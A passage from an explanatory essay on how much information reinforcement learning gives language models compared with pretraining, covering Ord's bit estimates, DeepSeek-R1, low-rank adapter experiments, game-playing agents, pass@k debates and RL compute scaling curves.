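The table compares one token with one attempt, but an attempt at a hard problem can take many thousands of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how this affects information efficiency in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an article for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative.

He began with pretraining. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, which is the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and he estimated that about 3 bits remain.

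Ord noted that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and a later version about 23,000. With more than 10,000 tokens per attempt and at most one bit of reward, RL gives the model less than 0.0001 bits per token. Agents get even less per token on long tasks. The research group METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens, read and written, on each task in one of its test suites. Ord guessed that about a million of these were output, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

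By these figures, pretraining yields about 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and 3 million times as much on long agentic tasks. The gap per unit of compute is wider, because an on-policy token takes between two and thirty times as much compute as a pretraining token. The gap also grows with the length of the task. Pretraining yields about the same number of bits per token however long the document is, but a single pass-or-fail reward for an attempt of T tokens yields at most 1/T bits per token. METR found that the length of task AI systems could complete was doubling every seven months. If the tokens per attempt grow in proportion, this maximum halves every seven months. It can also fall within a single training run because answers can get longer, as those of DeepSeek's model did.

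Ord checked his figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. He assumed it had about 10¹² parameters, which occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits of memory, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. This check is only weak support for his figure, because a network cannot use all its memory to store what it learns. Thinking Machines cite experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate GPT-4 could store only 0.2 bits per token. They also put the typical loss of a language model at around 1 bit per token. Using these figures instead would divide Ord's ratios by between 3 and 15, which still leaves a gap of thousands.

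Ord's figures are ceilings, and a model may learn much less than either one. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, although he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Written feedback has a far higher ceiling. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts it at 17,600 bits for a comment of 1,024 tokens, against 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10. Ord also accepted that some information is more useful than other information, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly matters.

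To explain why RL had nevertheless worked so well, he hypothesised that it makes models very good at a narrow range of tasks but less capable in general. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at the game they trained on, but its Go program could not play noughts and crosses, and training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. Pretraining covered everything people write about, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 gained abilities their developers had not expected as a result. He predicted that RL would produce fewer unexpected abilities.

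Ord's hypothesis is plausible, but the difference in breadth may have less to do with bits than with the choice of tasks. Developers run RL mainly on subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, and any method would give narrow improvements when trained on such tasks. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Chu and colleagues in which RL generalised to unfamiliar tasks better than supervised fine-tuning did. This suggests that learning from a small number of bits need not be narrow, but it does not refute Ord, because the comparison is with fine-tuning on demonstrations rather than with pretraining.

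### The ceiling of one published run

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model made by applying RL directly to a base model, in enough detail to work out a ceiling. Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and there were 10,400 updates:

32 × 16 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 rollouts

At one bit per rollout, 5.3 million rollouts provide at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. The reward also included a point for correct formatting, so it could take three values, which raises the maximum to 8.4 million bits.

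The amount the model could learn about which answers were right was probably much smaller. If a question has a single correct answer, the attempts at it overlap, because once one answer turns out to be right the others must be wrong. *sft v rl* proves that K attempts at such a question carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits about the answer. For 16 attempts that is 4.1 bits rather than 16, and for the whole run it is about 1.4 million bits. (Programming problems accept many different solutions, so the tighter limit does not apply to them.)

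During this run the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At Ord's 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies 5.3 million bits in about 1.8 million tokens, roughly the text of a dozen novels. No one would expect training a base model on a dozen more novels to raise its score that much, so bits from the two kinds of training can't be interchangeable.

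### A fairer formula

Critics of the formula object that −log₂ p and H(p) measure different things. The first is the information gained when a particular answer turns out to be correct, while the second is the average information gained across success and failure.

The mistake is easiest to see with only two possible answers. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. If it tries A and fails, B must be right, so a pass-or-fail reward gives exactly as much information as the answer itself. Yet the last row of the table lists the reward as giving three times as much, which is impossible because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether an attempt was right.

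A fair comparison averages both quantities over all the answers that might be correct. With two possible answers, the averages are always equal. With three answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a revealed answer carries 1.37 bits on average and a pass-or-fail reward carries 0.87. With 100,000 equally likely answers, the averages are 16.6 and 0.00018 bits, as in the top row.

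The correction removes RL's apparent advantage at high pass rates but not its disadvantage at low ones. That disadvantage is severe whenever there are many possible answers and the model gives the right one a low probability. This is true of a network learning language from scratch, so the objection does not refute Hubinger's premise in the case where the premise was already strongest.

### Why some bits are worth more

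A stronger objection is that most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with any given task. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, much of what a model fails to predict is presentation, such as whether the writer used "so" or "therefore", or which of two equivalent steps came first. The cross-entropy loss includes all of this. A pass-or-fail reward depends only on whether the answer was right, so nearly all the information it provides is about the task.

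Morris and colleagues describe how RL separates the features of an answer that help it succeed from those that are irrelevant. Helpful features turn up more often in rewarded attempts, so their effects add up as the model keeps sampling. Irrelevant features are equally common in successes and failures, so their effects tend to cancel out. A model that imitates a demonstration has no rewards to compare, so it has to treat every token as equally worth learning.

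This could explain why RL sometimes greatly improves a pretrained model within tens of updates. Thirty updates of the size DeepSeek used contain 15,360 rollouts, so their pass-or-fail rewards provide at most 15,360 bits. Pretraining would provide that many bits in about 5,000 tokens.

RL does not always produce such quick gains. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) gave a model 60 updates of RL after training it on demonstrations of how to diagnose faults in AI training runs. Its score rose by 0.22 points on familiar types of fault, which was too little to distinguish from chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The model repeated most of its remaining errors in every attempt, so the attempts in a group tended to score alike and gave RL few differences to learn from.

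The relevance argument weakens as tasks get longer. Suppose a fraction f of the bits in pretraining text is relevant to the task, while every bit of reward is. At Ord's 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies 3f relevant bits per token and RL supplies at most 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in an attempt. RL supplies more only if f is below 1/(3T). For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that means fewer than one pretraining bit in 30,000 is relevant, which is believable for a specialised skill and ordinary web text. For an attempt of a million tokens, it means fewer than one in 3 million. A fraction that small is much less believable for mid-training data, which developers select to resemble the task.

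A relevant bit can also come with a lot of noise. If an attempt of 10,000 tokens succeeds, the simple policy gradient makes all 10,000 tokens more likely, including any mistakes the model later corrected. It takes many attempts for these errors to average out. The relevance argument therefore explains how RL can do a lot with few bits, but it does not show that getting those bits takes little compute.

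Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found another reason not to treat a rise in score as a measure of information. They trained saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, on arithmetic word problems using random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. A version from the end of pretraining gained 4.3 points on average from random rewards and 79.5 from real ones. A slightly later version, from just after mid-training began, gained 26.8 points from random rewards, and four of its eight runs climbed from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

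Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. When random rewards do improve a model, the improvement must come from abilities that the model already had and that almost any training on such problems can bring out. The first comparison, between 4.3 points and 79.5, shows that a real reward can still matter a great deal. A large gain from RL may therefore come from information in the reward or from abilities learned in pretraining, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

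### How little an RL update has to store

If rewards carry few bits, a model should need little room to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large matrix of parameters W, the trainer leaves it frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

The constant γ sets the scale. The rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A, determines how many parameters the trainer can change. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

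The team compared adapters of different ranks with full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change, and searched for the best learning rate for each. In supervised training on two sets of demonstrations, small adapters matched full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind as they reached their capacity. In RL on two collections of mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning. They used Llama because the Qwen models had been pretrained on data that improved their mathematics, which would have made it harder to measure what RL added. A larger experiment with Qwen3 8B and harder problems gave almost identical learning curves at every rank they tried.

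The result is consistent with the bit count. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest adapter had almost ten times that many parameters. Because even the smallest adapter had so much spare capacity, the experiment could not show how small an adapter would have been enough.

Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters by freezing almost all of the adapter as well. They left as few as 13 trainable, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Qwen2.5 7B made four attempts at each of 7,500 school mathematics problems, three times over, and so received 90,000 rewards. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

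Some of that gain may come from the format of the test, because in another evaluation in the same paper, the same model scored 88.2% on those problems before training and 91.8% after. Stronger evidence comes from six test sets of harder mathematics, where training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

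Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) found something similar in programming, general knowledge and database queries as well. They trained a model with RL and then taught a second copy to reproduce its behaviour using a tiny update. The copy kept 84–97% of the first model's accuracy, although its update was on average almost 15,000 times more compressible. On mathematics, this worked better than running RL on the tiny update directly, which earned about 10% less reward in the same number of steps, so finding a good change to the model apparently takes a larger update than storing it.

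The adapter experiments therefore support Ord's premise that RL adds very few bits, but they count against the inference that RL must teach very little. They fit Morris and colleagues' suggestion that the model already has the knowledge and RL mainly changes how the model uses it, for example by making it write longer answers. A few hundred bits might select a good way of working from those that pretraining made available, but they could not store a language or a body of facts.

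The size of the final change also doesn't determine how much training it takes to find it. A six-digit combination lock stores only 20 bits, but someone who learns only whether each guess opens it will need half a million attempts on average. RL on a pretrained model is usually easier than that, because partly successful methods already earn some reward and the model can build on them. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open problem the question of when pass-or-fail rewards are enough to learn a task and when a learner needs richer supervision.

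## Starting reinforcement learning from a language model

When Hubinger made his argument in 2020, the most famous successes of RL were networks that started with random parameters and learned to play games through an enormous amount of practice. RL that starts from a pretrained model can work with far less practice. Researchers still disagree about whether it teaches the model anything new or only makes it more reliable.

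### Learning games from scratch

Atari video games were a standard test of reinforcement learning (RL) in the 2010s. DeepMind's DQN and its successor Rainbow practised each game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports that DQN then scored above human level on 24 of 53 games and the original Rainbow on 40. It also describes a version of Rainbow that scored above human level on 39 games with a twentieth of the practice, so some of the inefficiency came from the early algorithms rather than from RL itself.

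OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which a match lasts about 45 minutes and takes some 20,000 decisions. OpenAI (2019) reported that the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it then beat the world champions and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

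Training took about 800 petaflop/s-days, or 7 × 10²² operations. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the same computation would pretrain a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 1.6 trillion tokens. The main obstacle to using the method elsewhere was the amount of experience it needed rather than the computation. OpenAI acknowledged that collecting so much experience could be impractical outside a game or simulation.

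Dota training also had two advantages that most tasks lack. First, in self-play, a beginner plays another beginner and wins about half its games from the start, so the results are informative even while both sides play badly. A random network that has to write a working program has no equally weak opponent. Second, the team gave rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues considered these rewards important to the success of training.

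### Minecraft with and without human video

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools. Making a diamond pickaxe usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions with the mouse and keyboard. Even collecting a log from a nearby tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions. A policy that randomly chose to attack half the time would collect a log about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

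Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, gave their agent a start by imitation. They paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers keypresses from video. With this network they labelled 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained a second network to predict what the players did next. Finally they applied RL, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and compared three starting points:

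| Starting point for RL | Reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Almost none | Sticks, occasionally |
| Imitation of 70,000 hours of video | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| The same, plus further imitation of early-game videos | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The best agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute episodes, compared with 15% for skilled players, although the players made the pickaxe more often (12%). *Interpretability in Action* (2024) puts the agent's RL practice at more than 230,000 hours of game time, or about 26 years. The games are too different for an exact comparison with Dota's 45,000 years. The contrast with the first row of the table is clear, because only the starting point changed.

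The second agent got stuck at smelting iron. Baker and colleagues thought that it smelted too rarely, even with the right materials, for RL to reward it. Training on the extra videos solved this, although the only visible effect before RL was that the agent did familiar things more often, such as making 2.5 times as many crafting tables. Imitating recordings of people building houses had a much larger immediate effect, with 213 times as many crafting tables and the first stone tools, but in preliminary tests it was a worse starting point for RL. A model's performance before RL is therefore an imperfect guide to how much RL can improve it.

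RL can also erase what a model learned in pretraining. While the agent was learning to chop wood, it began to forget skills it would need later but had not yet been rewarded for. The team added a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes.

Among later agents that built on this work, STEVE-1 could follow written and visual instructions for short tasks, and GROOT learned to follow instructions given as gameplay videos. *GROOT* (2023) reports that the RL-trained VPT agent had lost most skills unrelated to finding diamonds, which fits Ord's suspicion that RL makes systems narrower. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, found diamonds without any human data, though with simpler controls and faster digging. It learned to predict the game and practised inside its own predictions. So RL from scratch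 can work in Minecraft, but only with a more informative method and an easier version of the task.

### Why the starting pass rate matters so much

Rewards carry little information at very low pass rates, and ordinary RL also makes poor use of the information they do carry. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, compare two goals for a problem with pass rate p. RL maximises p itself, while training on known answers maximises log p. Their gradients differ by one factor:

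∇ log p = ∇p / p

If the pass rate is one in a thousand, training on the answer pushes a thousand times as hard as RL does.

A toy model shows how the starting pass rate affects training time. Suppose a single adjustable number z sets the pass rate, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training follows the exact average gradient in small steps. RL then takes about 76 times as long to reach a pass rate of one half when it starts at one in a thousand as when it starts at one in ten. When training maximises log p instead, the lower start takes only 2.6 times as long as the higher one. A pretrained model that starts at one in ten therefore skips the stage where RL is slowest.

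Tajwar and colleagues saw the same thing with a network that sorts photographs into categories. RL rewarded the network for guessing the right category. Even with 1,024 guesses per photograph, it made little progress from its low starting point, whereas cross-entropy training improved it steadily. They then changed RL to divide the sum of the updates from correct guesses by the number of correct guesses, instead of by the total number of guesses as the standard method does. A single correct guess among 1,024 therefore counts in full. With enough guesses, the results of this version closely matched those of cross-entropy training.

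When every attempt at a task fails, better averaging cannot help, and the developer needs an easier task, partial rewards or examples of correct behaviour. Pretraining works so well as the first stage because it supplies such examples.

### How early RL can begin

RL needs surprisingly little pretraining to improve a model on easy problems. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied RL to copies saved along the way, rewarding correct final answers. One copy had seen only 4 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion that the usual rule of thumb would give a model of that size. RL raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%.

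From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did as well as the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, although the model never saw a worked solution during RL. (The fine-tuning used one solution per problem. With about 23 solutions per problem, it did better.)

For the earliest copies, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved greatly and others hardly at all, depending on the random seed. *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), an earlier post by the same group, reports that the group ran four seeds for these copies and published the best result. Good and bad runs earned almost the same reward in training, so a developer could not have told them apart without a separate test. The 18% therefore shows that RL can work at this stage, but a developer could not count on it.

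Early RL was not cheap either. In this study RL took several days, as pretraining did, while supervised fine-tuning took a few hours.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL alone did worse than the standard sequence however long the model had been pretrained. Bansal and colleagues also tried a model with 4 billion parameters, which started from a higher score, but RL raised its score no more than it raised the small model's. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the gain from RL, and RL then matched supervised fine-tuning. By the 6N rule, pretraining the larger model took four times the original compute, while pretraining the small model with the extra data took only 1.2 times. The extra data closely matched the test, with more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so the finding may not hold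 for text in general.

### Preparing a model for RL

Developers use this effect deliberately in mid-training, which raises the pass rate before the compute-intensive rollouts begin. VPT's extra imitation of early-game videos served the same purpose.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) measures this benefit by giving three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model a small, medium or large amount of further training on code, then the same brief fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The better a version could predict Cursor's own code before RL, the more reward it earned after a fixed number of RL steps. Three versions are too few to establish an exact relationship, but the direction agrees with the Carnegie Mellon experiment, in which mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone for the same total compute. Cursor used the same sequence of training stages for Composer 2 itself, starting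 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters.

These results change the meaning of Hubinger's second premise. RL's sample efficiency depends on the starting model, since the same algorithm can learn almost nothing from one model's attempts and a great deal from another's. A developer can increase it with next-token training, as long as suitable text exists. Where nobody has recorded people doing the task or something close to it, the original premise still largely applies.

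### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL depends so heavily on what the model can already do, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with pass rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose RL raises the pass rate on one problem from 1% to 60% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. Across the two problems, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. The trained model is far more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but on average it solves fewer problems within 256 attempts.

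Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

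The base models could have reached some of their correct answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind the correct answers to the hardest competition problems. They found at least one valid solution in five of the six clear cases. They also found that a base model assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. A model trained to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k, so the test can detect new abilities when a model learns them from a teacher.

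*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing in a 14-billion-parameter model, where pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The evidence is weak, because one problem in thirty would account for the whole drop.

An experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, is more informative. Their RL-trained model solved 19.8% of 120 competition problems at the first attempt, against 10.3% for its base model, but the lead disappeared at k = 256. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain.

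Some of the benefit came from simple habits. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the RL-trained model's pauses, cut accuracy by more than half. The RL-trained model had learned where a change of direction helps. The combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, compared with about 61% for the RL-trained model alone, so RL's useful choices can be kept without the full loss of variety.

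### The case that RL can add abilities

One reply is that the early experiments were too short or used unsuitable problems. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes researchers who hold that RL can find new solutions if the tasks are unfamiliar enough and training lasts long enough. *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged training can do this. But longer training is not sufficient by itself. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied RL to a trillion-parameter model, found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Most of the growth in the range of problems the model could solve came early, and further training mainly made it more reliable.

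The choice of problems may matter more than the length of training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training on only the hardest group raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier groups could lower it. On this account, a model loses variety by practising problems it can already solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise chose problems near the limit of the model's ability and raised pass@256 more consistently than standard RL.

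Both studies also count problems that the trained model solved and the base model never did. These counts need a control, because some "new" solutions would appear without any training. If the base model has a pass rate of 0.2% on a problem, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256 attempts.

Bansal and colleagues blame the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before RL. In their experiments, RL after fine-tuning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, whereas RL applied directly to the base model raised both. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the RL-trained model still led by more than eight points at k = 64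 and lost its lead only at 256.

The evidence from agents also does not rule out the base model overtaking the trained one at a few hundred attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information, and the agent's best result in two attempts exceeded its base model's best in sixteen. Cursor found that average and best-of-several scores rose together throughout Composer 2's training.

### What would decide it

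*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict definition. RL expands a model's abilities only if the trained model can solve some problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. This is too strict to be useful. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually write any solution by accident. By that standard no further training could add an ability, including imitation of a better model. (Software that forbids very unlikely tokens avoids this, but then the answer depends on where it draws the line.)

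A useful test of whether RL adds new abilities has to limit the number of attempts. It would be strong evidence that RL does so if a base model failed a million times at a task that can't be solved by guessing, and its RL-trained version succeeded within a few attempts. The problems should be absent from training, and the trained model should have had no demonstrations from a stronger one. The view that RL doesn't add new abilities would gain a lot of support if base models kept catching up within a few hundred attempts on long tasks, even after RL that concentrated on hard problems and preserved variety in the model's outputs.

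On long tasks, improvements in the reliability of each step multiply. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. RL would then have made the task achievable in practice, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. VPT's diamond pickaxe is probably an example, since the video-trained agent never completed the whole sequence before RL.

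Reinforcement learning is also worth paying for when it only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes complete. At Mechanize's estimate of $1.50 per attempt, 256 attempts at one frontier task cost $384, and someone still has to identify the successful one. An RL-trained model that succeeds at the first attempt saves that cost every time a customer uses it.

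## What more RL compute buys, and how much developers spend on it

A developer with a good base model and a working RL set-up has to decide how long to keep training. A little RL can improve a model a great deal, but the decision depends on how much the next unit of compute adds. Scaling studies estimate this directly by training models with increasing amounts of compute and fitting a curve to the results. Developers' spending on RL is less direct evidence of how much more compute helps.

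### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues used most of their 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how a model's pass rate depends on RL compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held back another 1,000. After every 100 updates, the model tried each of the held-back problems 16 times. The average pass rate followed this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

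C is the RL compute used so far, R(C) is the pass rate after that much compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half of its total gain, A − R₀, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours because early training often departs from the trend. The curve then predicted the second half closely. Its fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours, so the share of the total gain that the model had made after 50,000 GPU-hours was:

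1 / (1 + (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70) = 1 / 1.075 = 0.93

The same calculation for other amounts of compute shows how quickly the returns shrink:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 56% | 28 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 25 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 13 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 |
| 200,000 (extrapolated) | 99% | 2 |

The second half of the run used as much compute as the first but produced about 5% of the gain in pass rate. That is at most three percentage points, which assumes the model started with a pass rate of zero.

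These figures come from one model trained on one set of problems. More compute meant going over the same problems again, so the curve may have levelled off partly because the model had little left to learn from them. A developer who kept adding new and harder problems might get a different curve.

### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

Some changes to the training method raise the ceiling, while others only help the model reach it sooner. Using a larger model made the biggest difference. Llama-4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion parameters per token and has many more in total, had a ceiling of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way. It outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

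Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the smaller model's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 had the same effect. Both changes slowed early progress, and C_mid, the compute needed to reach half the total gain, rose from about 2,500 to about 11,000 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, the small-batch run had made 93% of its total gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run had made 46%. A team that stopped there would choose the small batch, although the large one overtakes it after some tens of thousands of GPU-hours. A team that relies on short experiments can therefore choose the wrong method unless it also extrapolates each curve.

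Other choices mainly affected speed. They included how the trainer averages over answers of different lengths, how it scales the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. The loss function seemed to change the ceiling when the team tested it on a basic method. The team then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid each choice in turn. Nearly all the resulting versions had ceilings within 0.02 of each other, which was the margin of error. Some of the low ceilings in the earlier tests may therefore have come from unstable training, as with the numerical precision problem, rather than from a limit on what the model could learn.

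### Why pretraining curves look different

Pretraining improves more steadily. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that prediction loss falls as a power law in compute, meaning that each doubling of compute reduces the loss by the same proportion. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this pattern held across several orders of magnitude.

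Khatri and colleagues tried fitting a power law to their longest run. Using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Using the data from 5,000 hours onwards, it predicted a ceiling of 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run levelled off. At high compute, however, their own formula turns into a power law for the distance to the ceiling:

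A − R(C) ≈ (A − R₀) · (C_mid / C)ᴮ

With B = 1.70, each doubling of compute divides the remaining gap by about 3.2. RL therefore closes the gap efficiently, but further doublings soon add little.

Part of the contrast comes from what the two curves measure. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so a model that solves every problem in a set cannot improve its score on that set, even if it could still learn to solve harder problems. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, and a model can keep reducing it by learning rarer words and facts, down to a limit that depends on how unpredictable the text is. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article on the study, makes this point and suggests using the RL curves to choose between algorithms for a given base model. It also notes that the study did not test how the results depend on the training data or how to choose the base model.

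It can be hard to tell whether a run is near its ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that most developers with limited compute never reach the plateau. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, and both predicted average scores well at up to twice the compute. The predictions were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to twice the compute for the small model and nearly three times for Scout. A developer planning a tenfold increase would have to extrapolate much further than either study did.

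### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

The companies that do the largest RL runs publish little about them. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord tried to estimate the returns from these runs using charts that OpenAI had released with its reasoning models o1 and o3. The o1 announcement had two charts of accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising with RL compute, and the other showed it rising with inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord could tell that each axis was logarithmic and covered a factor of about 100.

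Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference. The rounded percentages give a factor of about 4,300, so small errors in reading a chart can change such estimates a lot. A later chart for o3 fits the 10,000-fold estimate better, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

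Ord also compared two different models, o1 and o3. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3, and o1 needed about three times as many inference tokens to match it. That fits his rule, because tripling is about half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

He then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Published estimates suggested that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, so by his rule matching it with RL would take about a million times more RL compute.

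Ord argued that scaling RL had still been worthwhile because it started from so little compute. If RL grows from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only about 9%. If the two are already equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by almost ten. He thought leading developers were close to the point where the two are equal, and that one more tenfold increase would end the period in which RL could be scaled with little effect on the total.

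Even an expensive increase in RL compute can pay for itself if enough people use the model. Suppose a developer has spent P on pretraining and P on RL. Ten times as much RL costs an extra 9P. By Ord's rule, the new model can match the old one with a third of the tokens, which cuts the cost of serving by two-thirds. The extra RL pays for itself if serving the old model would have cost more than 13.5P over its lifetime. A small company would rarely spend that much on serving, but a company with a very popular product might.

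### Objections to the estimate

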